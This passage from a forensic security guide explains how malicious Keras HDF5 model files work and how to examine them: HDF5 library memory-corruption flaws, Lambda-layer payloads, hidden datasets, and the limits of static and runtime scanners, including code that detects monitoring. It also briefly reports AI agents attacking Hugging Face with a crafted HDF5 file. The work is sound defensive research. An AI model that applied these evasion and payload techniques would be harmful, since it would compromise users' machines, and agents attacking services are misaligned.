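| Shape bomb | `dataset.shape` and `dataset.dtype` | A size that fits inside the file |

A tool has to check whether a link is external before fetching the object, because the usual way to fetch one, `group[name]`, follows an external link and opens the other file. Using `getlink=True` returns only the link's description. The recursive listing in *Decoding HDF5* needs the object itself to tell whether it is a group or a dataset, so a tool built that way could open external files while the examiner believes the tool is only listing names. h5py's function for walking through a file, `visititems`, skips external links, so a scan that relies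 on it would not report them.

Soft links also need to be checked, because their paths may pass through an external link. Keras normally creates neither kind, so the simplest rule for a Keras model is to stop at any link that is not a hard link.

To check shapes, the examiner multiplies each dataset's dimensions together and then by the number of bytes per value. The 10 × 64 kernel in huntr's small network should come to 2,560 bytes. Keras does not normally compress its weights, so the total for all datasets should be slightly less than the size of the file. A total much larger than the file suggests a shape bomb or data stored elsewhere. The examiner should also compare each shape with the layer sizes in model_config, or in config.json for a .keras archive, and look for implausibly large layers.

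Somebody could replace the file after the examiner checks it, so the examiner should check and load the same private copy. The checks also rely on the HDF5 library to read the headers, so a malformed file could trigger a vulnerability in the library during the check.

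## What flaws does the HDF5 library itself have, and do they endanger the examiner?

A malformed file that exploits a flaw in the HDF5 C library harms the computer that opens it. This may be the examiner's computer, even if nobody loads the model.

### How a malformed file corrupts memory

A C program requests a block of memory of a certain size and then writes to it. C does not check that the data fits, whereas Python stops a program that tries to write an eleventh item into a ten-item list. Any extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may be other data or the address of a function that the program is about to call. The area that holds these blocks is called the heap, so this error is called a heap buffer overflow.

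HDF5 is prone to such errors because it takes many sizes from the file. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26197* (2026) describes an array type for which the file gives the size of one element, the number of elements and the total size. The library did not check that the total equalled the product of the other two, so a false number could make it read beyond the end of a block. OSV's *CVE-2026-17572* (2026) reports that versions up to 2.1.1 accepted a list whose entry count was larger than its maximum length.

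A more serious case, CVE-2026-106547, became public on 6 October 2026. vuln.today's *Hdf5*, a list of the library's known flaws, traces it to the code for fill values, the defaults for unwritten parts of an array. The overflow happens in three steps:

1. A program reads a dataset that has unwritten chunks.
2. The library uses the number type and dimensions recorded in the file to prepare the fill values.
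3. A function called H5VM_array_fill copies the fill value into a block of memory over and over. If the file's metadata doesn't match the size of the block, the function continues past the end.

Suppose the block has room for 100 four-byte values, or 400 bytes, but the metadata makes the library write 100 eight-byte values. The last 400 bytes overwrite other data. The attacker also chooses those bytes, because the fill value comes from the file.

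The flaw affects all versions before 2.2.0. It is triggered when a program reads the dataset's values, so listing names and shapes should not trigger it. Keras normally stores weights without chunks, so a dataset with missing chunks would be suspicious in a Keras model. The HDF Group's *Release of HDF5 2.2.0 (Newsletter #210)* lists fixes for four other CVEs but not this one, so someone who read only the announcement would have missed a strong reason to upgrade.

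### From four flaws to more than a hundred

In 2016, Cisco's Talos security group published four CVEs in HDF5 1.8.16, all of them memory errors caused by malformed files. In one, the library did not check whether an array had more dimensions than the reserved space could hold. Three more CVEs followed in 2022, but they affected gif2h5, a tool that converts GIF images to HDF5. Exploiting them required a malicious GIF, so opening a model file could not trigger them. The HDF Group has since removed the tool.

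Recent counts are much larger. The HDF Group's *Strengthening the HDF5 Ecosystem* (February 2026) counts 127 vulnerabilities since 2016 and reports that 126 had fixes, with the last fix due in version 2.1.0. vuln.today lists 134, including at least 26 from 2025, 17 from 2026, and a group from 2024 that affects versions up to 1.14.3.

These totals are a poor measure of how dangerous the library is. Heber and Pourmal found that the CVE history includes duplicates, rejected reports, flaws in tools that no longer exist and some entries that don't concern HDF5. More people have probably been looking for flaws, so the increase doesn't show that the code has become worse.

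The newest release can still have flaws even when a high share of reported ones have been resolved. Several records from August 2026 list every version through 2.3.0 as affected. Version 2.3.0 was still in development then, so upgrading to 2.2.0 did not remove those flaws.

### Crashes, code execution and severity scores

Researchers have demonstrated many crashes in the HDF5 library. Code execution is plausible, but for most of the flaws nobody has demonstrated it. NVD's *CVE-2026-26200 Detail* (2026) describes a heap overflow that can crash a program and "potentially" let an attacker run code, but says the real-world chance of this is "currently unknown". To take control, an attacker must overwrite useful data in memory and then direct the program to suitable instructions. Modern operating systems make this harder by placing code at unpredictable addresses and blocking execution of memory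 that holds data.

Some flaws could leak data without giving the attacker control. According to vuln.today, CVE-2026-19027 lets a malformed compressed dataset make the library read neighbouring memory, which can end up among the dataset's values. OpenAI's agents got a similar result against Hugging Face, possibly through a flaw outside HDF5.

Each CVE usually has a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scores for HDF5 vary widely, even for flaws with nearly the same effect:

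| Flaw | Effect | Score | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-32608 | Corrupts the address of the next instruction | 9.8 | Counted as an attack over a network |
| CVE-2026-19024 | Crash | 8.2 | Counts harm to other systems |
| CVE-2026-26200 | Heap overflow | 7.8 | Counts stolen and altered data |
| CVE-2026-19028 | Crash | 6.8 | Counts only the crash |
| CVE-2026-29043 | Heap overflow | 5.5 | Counts only the crash |
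| CVE-2025-6269 | Heap overflow | 1.9 | Probably reduced because only a demonstration exists |

The two heap overflows from 2026 have almost identical descriptions. Their entries in a public exploit database, *CVE-2026-26200* and *CVE-2026-29043*, have score details that differ only in the assumed damage. The lower score is based on a crash alone, while the higher one is based on an attacker also being able to read and change data.

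The scores for the two crash flaws differ in a similar way. The score in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-19024* (2026) includes serious disruption to systems other than the one that opened the file. The score in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-19028* (2026) leaves this out but is otherwise the same. It is hard to see why only one of the crashes should spread to other systems.

Assessors also disagree about whether to classify a malicious file as a local or a network attack. The file may come from the internet, but it does harm only when a program on the computer opens it. The 9.8 score is for a network attack that needs no action by the victim, so it doesn't fit the case of an examiner, who has to open the file.

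The 1.9 is probably a side effect of CVSS version 4.0. By default, this version scores a flaw as if attackers were already using it, and the score is lower if only a demonstration is public. vuln.today gives another 2025 flaw both 4.8 and 1.9, which fits this explanation. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-44904*, scores can also depend on how a supplier built the software. The affected versions and the action that triggers a flaw are more useful to an examiner than its score.

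### The August 2026 audit

Heber and Pourmal published their 219-page audit on 31 August 2026, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It covers the file format, the C library, its command-line tools and plugins, and some of the software that uses them. Heber and Pourmal examined specifications, selected source code, CVE records, fixes and public discussions. They did not run a penetration test or review the code line by line. The audit was not independent, since Heber works for the HDF Group.

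The audit rates specific scenarios by combining four levels of impact with four levels of exposure, meaning how easily and how often the scenario could arise. Besides the critical rating for the Hugging Face scenario, its fourteen findings include four rated high, four rated moderate to high, and five rated moderate. Half of the ratings are provisional because some of the evidence is incomplete. Five findings concern applications such as Keras and the Hugging Face service. The other nine concern the library, its tools and the format:

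| What could go wrong | Rating |
|---|---|
| Malformed metadata corrupts memory in older library versions | High |
| A malicious file exploits h5dump | Moderate to high |
| Someone encrypts the data but leaves sensitive names and descriptions readable | Moderate to high |
| The disk fills up during writing and damages the file | Moderate to high |
| A crash or power cut during writing damages the file | Moderate to high |
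| A malformed file crashes a program or exhausts its resources | Moderate |
| An archived file needs a compression filter that no longer exists | Moderate |
| HDF5 2.0 and 2.1 reject some valid files | Moderate |
| Older versions accept contradictory files that HDF5 2.0 rejects | Moderate |

Several of these problems can occur without an attacker, so a malformed structure does not prove an attack. An interrupted save can leave a malformed model, and if a file opens in HDF5 1.14 but fails in 2.0, the software that wrote it may be faulty.

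Heber and Pourmal trace most of the CVE history for malicious files to one recurring mistake. The library uses a size, count or position from the file before checking it. This causes overflows and crashes, and fixing one leaves similar mistakes elsewhere. For example, the October 2026 flaw reached H5VM_array_fill through the fill-value code. Julia's *JLSEC-2026-318* describes an earlier overflow in the same function, which affected versions up to 1.14.3 and involved a different part of the library.

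The audit also found that some checks may be missing from the released software. C programmers use assertions to state conditions that should always be true, such as "the record size is not zero". During development, a false assertion stops the program. Developers often switch assertions off for release, and HDF5's build system does this too. If an assertion was the only check on a number from the file, the released library doesn't check that number.

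A public list of these cases gives an unverified estimate of 50 to 100. Some may have another check elsewhere, so the audit did not give this problem a risk rating.

In one demonstrated case, a B-tree header in the file declares a record size of zero, and the library crashes when it divides by that number. A file can trigger this crash even if the examiner never reads its data. It happened with `h5dump -H`, which prints only a file's structure, and when a program opened the file, opened a group and requested basic information about it. The test used a development copy of version 2.3.0 built with release settings, and the audit does not establish which released versions have the flaw.

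### Inspection tools are exposed too

h5dump is an obvious first tool for examining an HDF5 file, and it has had serious flaws of its own. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34734* (2026) describes a use-after-free in version 1.14.1-2 and earlier. In this type of error, a program gives a block of memory back and then continues to use it, although the block may by then contain something else. Here the library released information about a dataset's number type, then used it while converting records that contain several fields. The result can be a crash and possibly code execution. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a proof of concept exists.

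Old versions of HDF5 remain in use. As of May 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-34734* listed the HDF5 packages in two older Debian Linux releases, bullseye and bookworm, as vulnerable. vuln.today lists another use-after-free, CVE-2026-92627, that also affects newer versions. This flaw is in the handling of multi-field records in every version before 2.3.0, and h5dump can trigger it.

Other flaws are in the filters that compress or check data. Fletcher32, for example, stores a four-byte checksum at the end of each chunk, so the library subtracts four from the chunk's size to get the length of the data. If a malformed chunk has only three bytes, the result should be −1, but the variable can't hold a negative number and wraps around to an enormous positive one. The library then reads far past the end of the chunk and crashes. Lutra Security says h5dump and h5ls, a tool that lists a file's contents,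 can trigger this.

Keras doesn't normally use these filters, so their presence in a model is a warning sign. An examiner can check the dataset headers for them before reading any values. This avoids the flaws in the filter code, but not those in the code that reads headers.

MLT and other tools built on h5py inherit the flaws of whichever HDF5 version h5py uses. SHAPE5 avoids HDF5's memory errors, although GNU poke, which it uses, could have its own flaws.

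These flaws therefore do endanger the examiner's work, most likely by causing a crash. A crash interrupts the examination but also gives the examiner a reason to inspect the bytes that caused it. Code execution is less likely but would be much worse, since the attacker could alter evidence or read other cases on the same computer. An examiner should not open a suspect file on a machine that holds other evidence or case files.

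### TensorFlow's plugin flaw

The flaw CVE-2026-2492 let HDF5 look for plugins in an unsecured folder. Each filtered dataset records its filter only as a number, and if the library doesn't have that filter built in, it can search certain folders for a plugin that provides it.

According to Zero Day Initiative's *TensorFlow HDF5 Library Uncontrolled Search Path Element Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026), an attacker must already be able to run code on the computer to exploit the flaw. A downloaded model isn't enough by itself, because the file can name a filter but can't install the plugin. The danger is greatest on a shared machine, such as a university server.

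An anonymous researcher reported the flaw in March 2025, and the advisory appeared eleven months later with a fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-2492* (2026) lists only TensorFlow 2.17.0 as affected but gives the status of other versions as "unknown", so an examiner shouldn't assume neighbouring versions are safe. The record includes scores of 7.0 from the Zero Day Initiative and 7.8 from Red Hat, which considered the attack easier to carry out.

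HDF5 2.2.0 can check a plugin's digital signature before loading it, but Heber and Pourmal point out that upgrading alone does not turn this feature on. Someone has to build the library with the right setting and give it a list of trusted keys.

### Which HDF5 library does Python use?

Updating HDF5 on a computer may not update the copy that opens the model. The ready-made h5py packages from pip, Python's usual installer, include their own HDF5 library, so a Linux system update can replace the library that h5dump uses and leave h5py's copy unchanged. In Conda, another package manager, h5py normally uses the HDF5 package in the same environment. The h5py package from a Linux distribution normally uses the system's library.

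Keras reads HDF5 models through h5py, so the TensorFlow version doesn't reveal the HDF5 version either. Two people with the same TensorFlow release can have different HDF5 libraries, and no single version number applies to all current installations. This command prints the version that h5py uses:

```
python -c "import h5py; print(h5py.version.hdf5_version)"
```

It has to run in the same Python environment as the program under investigation, and it doesn't open any model file. For h5dump, `h5dump --version` gives the corresponding version number.

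Vulnerability scanners may miss the copy of HDF5 bundled with h5py. For CVE-2026-17572, OSV lists affected packages from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and Julia, but none from Python's package index. A scanner that checks installed Python packages against this record would probably not warn about h5py, even if the bundled copy were vulnerable.

A version number may not show whether a flaw has been fixed, because Linux distributions often add security fixes to an old version without changing its main number. For those packages, the distribution's security tracker is a better guide. A pip package that reports HDF5 1.14.6 is easier to judge. It is too new to have the h5dump flaw CVE-2026-34734 but old enough to have the fill-value overflow, which a system update won't fix. The user needs an h5py package that contains HDF5 2.2.0 or later, or has to build h5py against a newer library.

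## Which tools detect malicious models, and what do they miss?

Tools for finding malicious models use static inspection, which reads a file without loading the model, or runtime detection, which loads the model on an isolated machine and records what it does. Many of these tools handle only pickle files, so their results are often of little use for assessing HDF5 files.

### Reading the code in a Lambda layer

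A static check for embedded code in a legacy .h5 model has five steps:

1. Open the file with h5py and read the model_config attribute.
2. Parse the JSON and find every layer with the class name "Lambda".
3. Decode the layer's base64 text to get the bytes that marshal produced.
4. Make the bytes readable. A disassembler lists the bytecode instructions one by one, and a decompiler reconstructs approximate Python source code from them.
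5. Judge what the function does, mainly from what it calls.

None of these steps runs the function. JFrog recommends almost the same procedure with its H5-LAMBDA rule, and suggests the decompiler pycdc for step 4. pycdc reads the bytecode itself, so the examiner doesn't have to pass untrusted bytes to Python's marshal module.

Step 4 depends on the Python version. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes adding the header of a .pyc file, Python's usual format for compiled code, to the start of the decoded bytes. The header identifies the Python version, and ordinary decompilers then accept the result. A legacy .h5 model has no standard field for the Python version, so an examiner may have to try several. The keras_version attribute narrows the choice, since each Keras release supports only some Python versions.

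Step 5 is easy in extreme cases. The squaring function `lambda x: x ** 2` contains a few arithmetic instructions and refers to nothing outside itself. A function that runs a system command contains the names of the module and function it uses to do so, and an image classifier has no obvious reason to run system commands.

Other cases are harder to judge. A function that opens a file may be loading a list of words that the model needs. An attacker can also encrypt the real instructions and have the function decrypt and run them. The examiner would then find a block of unreadable characters next to a call to `exec`, which runs text as Python code. This is highly suspicious, but it doesn't reveal what the attack does.

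Zhao and colleagues' tool, MalHug, partly automates this judgement with taint analysis, which follows data through a program from a source, such as a function that reads the user's login name, to a sink, such as a function that sends a web request. Both functions are common in harmless programs, but a Lambda layer that reads the login name and sends it to an unknown server is much more likely to be stealing information. MalHug also searches the code for text patterns typical of malware, because a shell command stored as text doesn't show up as a Python function call.

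### What MalHug found on Hugging Face

Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company. They covered 705,991 model repositories, of which 133,058 contained no model. MalHug found 91 malicious models; 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 were Keras models with malicious Lambda layers. The study does not give separate counts of .h5 and .keras files among the 15. Some of the 91 were demonstrations by security researchers that did no direct harm.

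Keras accounts for only a sixth of the malicious models, but it also accounts for a small share of the platform. The study's counts allow a rough comparison:

| Format | Models | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle and related formats, including PyTorch | 362,589 | 76 | 1 in 4,771 |
| Keras | 17,739 | 15 | 1 in 1,183 |

The Keras rate is about four times as high. Fifteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and a few researchers uploading demonstrations could account for much of the difference. Still, these figures don't suggest that Keras files are safer because fewer people use them.

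MalHug found 72 Lambda layers before reviewing any code. If each was in a different model, 57 of the 72 models were not malicious, so about four in five alarms would have been false for a scanner that flagged every Lambda layer.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many malicious models MalHug missed, because they had no good collection of models with known contents to test it on. The 15 Keras models it flagged are therefore a minimum.

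MalHug's published algorithm has two weaknesses that could let malicious Keras models through:

- **It reads only the top-level list of layers.** Keras allows a whole model to serve as one layer of another model, and the inner model has its own list. The algorithm would not reach a Lambda layer there.
- **It stops at the first Lambda layer.** The file exploit.h5, which HiddenLayer examined, seems to contain both a harmless Lambda layer and a test payload. If a tool decompiles only the layer at which it stopped, an attacker can put a harmless one first.

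The software Ant Group uses may be more thorough than the published algorithm. An examiner can avoid both problems by searching the JSON for Lambda layers at every depth and decoding all of them.

### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans uploaded files automatically. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) lists the site's scanners: the antivirus program ClamAV, a check of the modules that pickle files import, and products from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. In October 2025, Hugging Face announced that it would also use VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on the same file.

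General antivirus software is a weak defence against malicious models. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, submitted five of MalHug's malicious models to VirusTotal, and none of its 64 scanners detected any of them. A free scanner made for pickle files easily detected the malicious code.

An earlier paper by Digregorio's group, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), tested the Protect AI and JFrog scanners on Keras files. Protect AI's warning about Lambda layers was based on their presence rather than what their functions did, so harmless layers also triggered it. Yet the scanner did not flag a .keras file whose Lambda layer started a command shell. The equivalent .h5 file received no label, which a user could easily mistake for a clean result.

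JFrog's scanner rated the malicious Lambda models "Unsafe" and cleared harmless models without a Lambda layer. But it also rated harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe" and described them as containing malicious code. This is surprising, because JFrog states that it extracts, decompiles and analyses the code in every TensorFlow HDF5 model. The companies may have improved their scanners since these tests. JFrog warns in its documentation, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, that its Xray scanner and Hugging Face may each flag models that the other passes.

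### ModelScan, ModelAudit and the gaps in coverage

ModelAudit and Protect AI's ModelScan are scanners that people can run on their own computers. According to Zhao and colleagues, ModelScan can find Lambda layers in Keras models, but it looks for unsafe libraries and functions without analysing what the code does with them.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested ModelScan and ModelAudit on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, all pickle-based. ModelScan detected 75 of the malicious files and raised 16 false alarms. ModelAudit detected 82 but raised false alarms on 91, more than a third of the harmless files. These error rates don't apply to .h5 files, where a scanner has to look for different things.

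The next table compares how the tools handle five dangers in a .h5 file. "Not tested" means none of the studies discussed here tried the tool on a file with that danger.

| Tool | Lambda code | External references | Oversized shapes | Unexpected objects | Trailing bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | Yes, and decompiles it | No | No | No | No |
| ModelScan | Yes, without analysing its behaviour | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
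| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Protect AI on Hugging Face | Gave no label in the 2025 test | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| JFrog's H5-LAMBDA | Yes, but may flag harmless code | Outside this rule | Outside this rule | Outside this rule | Outside this rule |
| MLT | Prints model_config but doesn't check it | No | Prints shapes but doesn't check them | Top level only | No |

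MalHug's entries follow from its published algorithm, which reads only model_config in a .h5 file. JFrog may have other rules for the dangers that H5-LAMBDA does not cover.

A clean result from one of these scanners is, at best, evidence that a file contains no embedded code. It doesn't show that the weights come from the model file, or that the file will fit in memory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used an HDF5 file with no code, so it would have passed a Lambda check, and only a separate check of the dataset headers would have caught it.

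### Ordinary TensorFlow functions that can do harm

Scanners that rely on lists can also miss some of the operators that a SavedModel can use to read and write files. A list may include TensorFlow's obvious file operators but omit others that do the same work under harmless-sounding names. This matters to Keras users because TFSMLayer can load a SavedModel.

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, searched for such operators systematically. They gave a large language model the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 and tools for searching the documentation and the web, and asked it to find functions that TensorFlow stores in a saved model and that can read or write files or send or receive data. They then checked the results by hand. One of the functions normally loads training records but can also read other files. Another, intended for printing messages, can add text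 to a file, and a third, intended for debugging, can send data to another computer.

They describe two demonstration attacks, one that sends out a private file and one that downloads a malicious program. The printed code relies on TensorFlow's operator for calling Python, which HiddenLayer found did not persist in a saved graph, so the examples may not work as printed on a victim's computer. The danger is still real, because Ali and Case ran four similar attacks published by another research team, as did Digregorio and colleagues.

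Nabeel and Starov also propose a detector that uses a language model to examine the graph of a suspect SavedModel. The language model identifies operators that could read, write, send or receive data, then checks for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file from it and sending the contents elsewhere. Checking sequences is sensible because each operator may be harmless by itself. But the paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how well the detector works.

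The detector also doesn't examine Python bytecode in .h5 files. CVE-2025-9905 showed that Keras 3 still ran Lambda code from these files with safe_mode on. Nabeel and Starov presented their paper days later, in late September 2025, and were too optimistic in describing Lambda attacks as increasingly impractical on the grounds that newer versions of TensorFlow have deprecated the layer.

### Watching a model run

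To open a file, contact another computer or start another program, a program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call. Runtime detection records the system calls made while a model loads and, in some tools, while it makes a prediction. An attacker can disguise the code in a model file in many ways, but the code still has to make a system call to open any file it steals.

Three systems from 2026 use this idea, with different rules for recognising an attack:

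| | DynaHug | RE-MOAT | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an alarm when | The mix of system calls is unusual | An action is not on a permitted list | A sequence of actions matches a type of attack |
| Can monitor | Loading | Loading and prediction | Loading and prediction |
| Tested on .h5 models | No | Yes | Supports them, but reports no separate results |
| Time per model | Median 3.5 seconds | Adds up to about 5.5 seconds | Median 12.3 seconds |

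**RE-MOAT**, by Digregorio and colleagues, is the tool most relevant to HDF5. Its permitted lists rely on the observation that models in the same framework behave very similarly. Loading a Keras model involves reading the model file and some framework files, but shouldn't involve contacting a server. To build the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated, including 100 legacy .h5 models, and about 1,000 models from Hugging Face. They checked each new kind of action by hand before permitting it. The finished lists have only 27 different entries in total.

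The researchers then tested RE-MOAT on 31 demonstration attacks, including Lambda attacks through CVE-2024-3660 and CVE-2025-9905, and it detected all of them. No rule was specific to any of the flaws, so the result is good evidence that the method can catch attacks that use new flaws. The researchers also discovered the problem with TFSMLayer during this work, when they noticed that harmless models with this layer were reading unexpected files.

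In a larger test, RE-MOAT loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face, including .h5 files. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious, so the false-alarm rate in this test was very low. The researchers didn't inspect the unflagged files, so we don't know how many attacks RE-MOAT missed. They left out another 10,815 files that needed extra software to run. The paper doesn't report how many of the loaded or flagged files were .h5.

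**DynaHug**, by Nambiar and colleagues, learns how models normally behave when loaded instead of using a manually checked list. It counts each type of system call during loading and compares the counts with those of popular models for the same task. Among text-generation models, it detected all 25 real malicious models and 1,986 of 2,000 that the researchers had injected with malicious code. It raised one false alarm among 2,025 harmless models. Among models that extract features from text or images, it detected only 13 of 17 real malicious ones.

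All of these were PyTorch models. When Ali and Case tried DynaHug on their 336 test files, it flagged every one, including all 252 harmless files. The test was harsh because they used the version trained on text-generation models, and many of the files were for other tasks. Still, it shows that DynaHug's low false-alarm rate depends on matching the suspect model to the right training examples. DynaHug would need to be retrained for Keras.

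**ModelShield**, by Ali and Case, looks for 195 sequences of actions that indicate an attack. One sequence is reading a private login key, connecting to another computer and sending data to it. ModelShield also marks the start of each call to a function such as `load_model` and follows any processes the call starts. This separates the model's actions from the computer's background activity.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files but detected only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Most of the 37 misses were files whose code ran without doing anything ModelShield classifies as harmful, including 16 that only printed a message. Others needed missing software or worked only on Windows.

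On nearly the same collection, RE-MOAT missed 21 of the 80 models originally labelled malicious. Digregorio and colleagues report no misses because they reclassified those 21 as harmless. That is reasonable for a tool that protects a computer, since code that only prints a message does no damage. A forensic examiner would still want to know that somebody had put code in the file, and static inspection is better at showing that.

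### False alarms

Malicious models are so rare that even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from their survey and got 565 alarms in total. Manual inspection confirmed eight malicious models, so about 99 per cent of the alarms were false. People who see this many false alarms will probably start to ignore the scanners' warnings.

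Many of these alarms come from functions with both harmless and harmful uses. MalHug's survey found 3,775 uses of one Python function in pickle files that Hugging Face labels unsafe, and none was malicious. Lambda layers create the same problem in Keras files. Decompiling the code reduces false alarms, but a person often has to make the final decision.

ModelScan flagged two of the four SavedModel attacks and ModelAudit flagged all four, but both tools gave identical warnings for harmless models that contained the same operators. Ali and Case therefore did not count any of these warnings as detections.

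### Attacks that scanners miss

Static scanners tend to miss new kinds of attack. When CVE-2025-1550 became public in March 2025, Protect AI wrote a rule for it. Digregorio and colleagues report that, weeks later, other scanners on Hugging Face still did not flag files that exploited it. Ali and Case tested scanners against 25 published ways of disguising attacks in pickle-based files. ModelScan detected 9, ModelAudit 19 and ModelShield all 25.

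Runtime detection can recognise an attack only if the attack happens during the test. Malicious code can wait for a certain date, computer or input. HiddenLayer's image classifier, for instance, leaked a file only when it received particular images. ModelShield makes a prediction with an artificial input of the right type, which would be unlikely to trigger the leak. RE-MOAT's survey of Hugging Face made no predictions with the models.

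Malicious code can also check whether it is being monitored. RE-MOAT monitors the model through Linux's debugging interface, which a program can detect, and it has no defence against code that runs harmlessly while monitored. ModelShield collects its records inside the Linux kernel, where the model's process can't see the monitoring, but malicious code could still look for other signs that it is on a test machine.

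ModelShield's test environments all use Python 3.9, so a Lambda payload built for a newer version might crash there but still work on the victim's computer. An examiner should treat a crash during loading as inconclusive and try another Python version.

The HDF5 attacks that need no code would probably give mixed results:

- **External storage.** Opening an unrelated private file while loading a model should violate RE-MOAT's permitted list. ModelShield might miss it, because it generally waits for a harmful step after the file is read, such as sending the data, and the attack on Keras has no such step during loading.
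- **Malformed files.** Ali and Case acknowledge that a file which crashes the program reading it may produce no recognisable sequence of system calls. The crash is then the only warning.
- **Hidden data.** Neither an extra dataset nor data in the weights causes any suspicious system calls.

None of the three studies tested these cases on HDF5 files, so the first two are predictions from how the tools work.

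### How much of the evidence concerns HDF5?

The surveys cover huge numbers of models but few Keras files, and they rarely report results for .h5 separately:

| Survey | Models or files | Keras or TensorFlow share | Malicious | Malicious Keras models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | 705,991 repositories | 17,739 Keras models | 91 | 15 |
| RE-MOAT, 2026 | 77,974 files | Not reported | 23 | Not reported |
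| ModelShield, 2026 | 145,000 models | About 1,160 | 41 | 0 |

ModelShield found no malicious Keras models, but its sample was too small to show that they have disappeared. Keras and TensorFlow models together made up 0.8 per cent of the sample, or about 1,160 models. At MalHug's rate of one in 1,183, a sample of that size would contain about one malicious model on average, and none more than a third of the time. The 1,160 also include formats other than .h5.

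Counts of malicious models are also a poor guide to the number of criminal attacks. Many of the 41 models ModelShield found have names that identify them as demonstrations of how to get past a scanner, and Ali and Case describe only two as real malware. One of the two was a PyTorch file that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days before ModelShield found it.

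Other research has skipped HDF5 entirely. DynaHug's developers chose PyTorch because it accounted for about 95 per cent of known malicious models on Hugging Face, and a 2024 study that injected harmful code into Hugging Face models also excluded HDF5. Leaving it out is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the known share of malicious Keras models partly reflects where researchers have looked.

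The direct evidence on how well tools detect malicious .h5 files therefore comes from a few hand-made Lambda models and RE-MOAT's demonstration attacks. A useful next test would run all the scanners on one labelled collection of .h5 files that includes harmless Lambda layers, nested models, external references, oversized arrays and foreign datasets. Current error rates for pickle files are almost no help in predicting how the scanners would handle these cases.

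## How would an investigator examine a suspect HDF5 model, step by step?

The order of the steps matters because each is riskier than the last. Hashing reads the file as plain bytes, opening it with h5py makes the HDF5 library interpret its structures, and calling load_model may run code from it. An examiner who starts with the safest steps keeps their results if a later step crashes the computer.

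In this invented example, a garden-supply company downloads leaf_classifier.h5 from a public repository. The file is 1,900,000 bytes long and contains a network with 100,000 trainable parameters that recognises plant diseases in photographs. An employee loads it on a Windows laptop. The next day, the company sees in its firewall log that the laptop contacted an unfamiliar web address, and asks an investigator whether the model was responsible.

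### Preserving the evidence

The investigator first makes a complete image of the laptop's disk. This preserves the model, its timestamps and the system's logs, whereas copying only the file could change its timestamps. The company has already restarted the laptop, so anything that was only in memory is gone.

Next, the investigator calculates the model file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing even one bit of the file would produce a different hash, so a matching hash later will show that the evidence is unchanged. The hash doesn't show whether the file is safe or whether someone altered it earlier.

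The hash should be stored separately from the file. The HDF Group calls a chain of hashes stored inside an HDF5 file tamper-evident but not tamper-proof, because anyone who can write to the file can recalculate the whole chain. The investigator therefore records the hash in the case notes and gives the company a copy. The notes also list who has had the evidence, when, and what they did with it, a record known as the chain of custody.

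The repository is evidence too, and its owner can change it at any time. The investigator downloads every available version of the model, the description page and the upload history. There are two versions:

- The March version is 1,238,008 bytes long.
- The June version is 1,900,000 bytes long and has the note "fix preprocessing". Its hash matches the laptop's file.

The investigator does all further work on a read-only copy of the June file, after checking the copy's hash. The machine used is isolated, with no network connection, passwords, cloud keys or files from other cases. Heber (2026) recommends giving programs that read untrusted HDF5 files as little disk access as possible. A virtual machine works well because the investigator can reset it after each step.

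### Raw bytes first

The investigator begins with tools that don't use the HDF5 library, and examines the superblock first, then the root group's header, then the datasets. The HDF Group's *Inside HDF5* (2026), a hands-on session with GNU poke, follows the same order.

In this case the HDF5 signature is at byte 0, so there is no user block. The superblock gives the end of the HDF5 content as 1,900,000 bytes, which equals the file's length, so no data follows that content. If the superblock were damaged, h5markers could still find other structures from their signatures.

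The investigator searches for the signatures of other file types and finds one for a ZIP archive near byte 1,238,000. A short signature can occur by chance in a large block of numbers, so the investigator copies out the bytes from that position to check. They form a complete archive containing a Windows program, which antivirus software identifies as a password stealer. It isn't yet clear whether the archive belongs to any object in the HDF5 file.

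### Links, shapes and objects

The investigator next checks the headers for external links, external storage, virtual datasets and oversized arrays. This is done before listing the contents because an ordinary listing tool might follow a link and open another file. Heber advises inspection services to identify such dependencies without accessing them. This file has only hard links, and its declared shapes are small. If it had contained an external reference, the investigator would have noted the path and left the data unread.

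The investigator can now list the groups and datasets. Everything fits the usual Keras layout except one dataset in the root group, labels_v2, which holds 300,000 single-byte numbers. The name suggests a list of plant diseases, but the bytes look random, as compressed or encrypted data would.

Keras would ignore this dataset, so the investigator looks for something that might use it. They save model_config as text, search it for Lambda layers at every depth, and find one named "scale". They then decode its function without running it. The function requests a key from the web address in the firewall log, uses the key to decrypt labels_v2, and runs the result as Python code.

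The investigator keeps the original JSON text as well as the parsed version. If an object contains the same name twice, Python's JSON reader keeps only the last value, so the parsed version can omit data that is in the file.

### Is it necessary to load the model?

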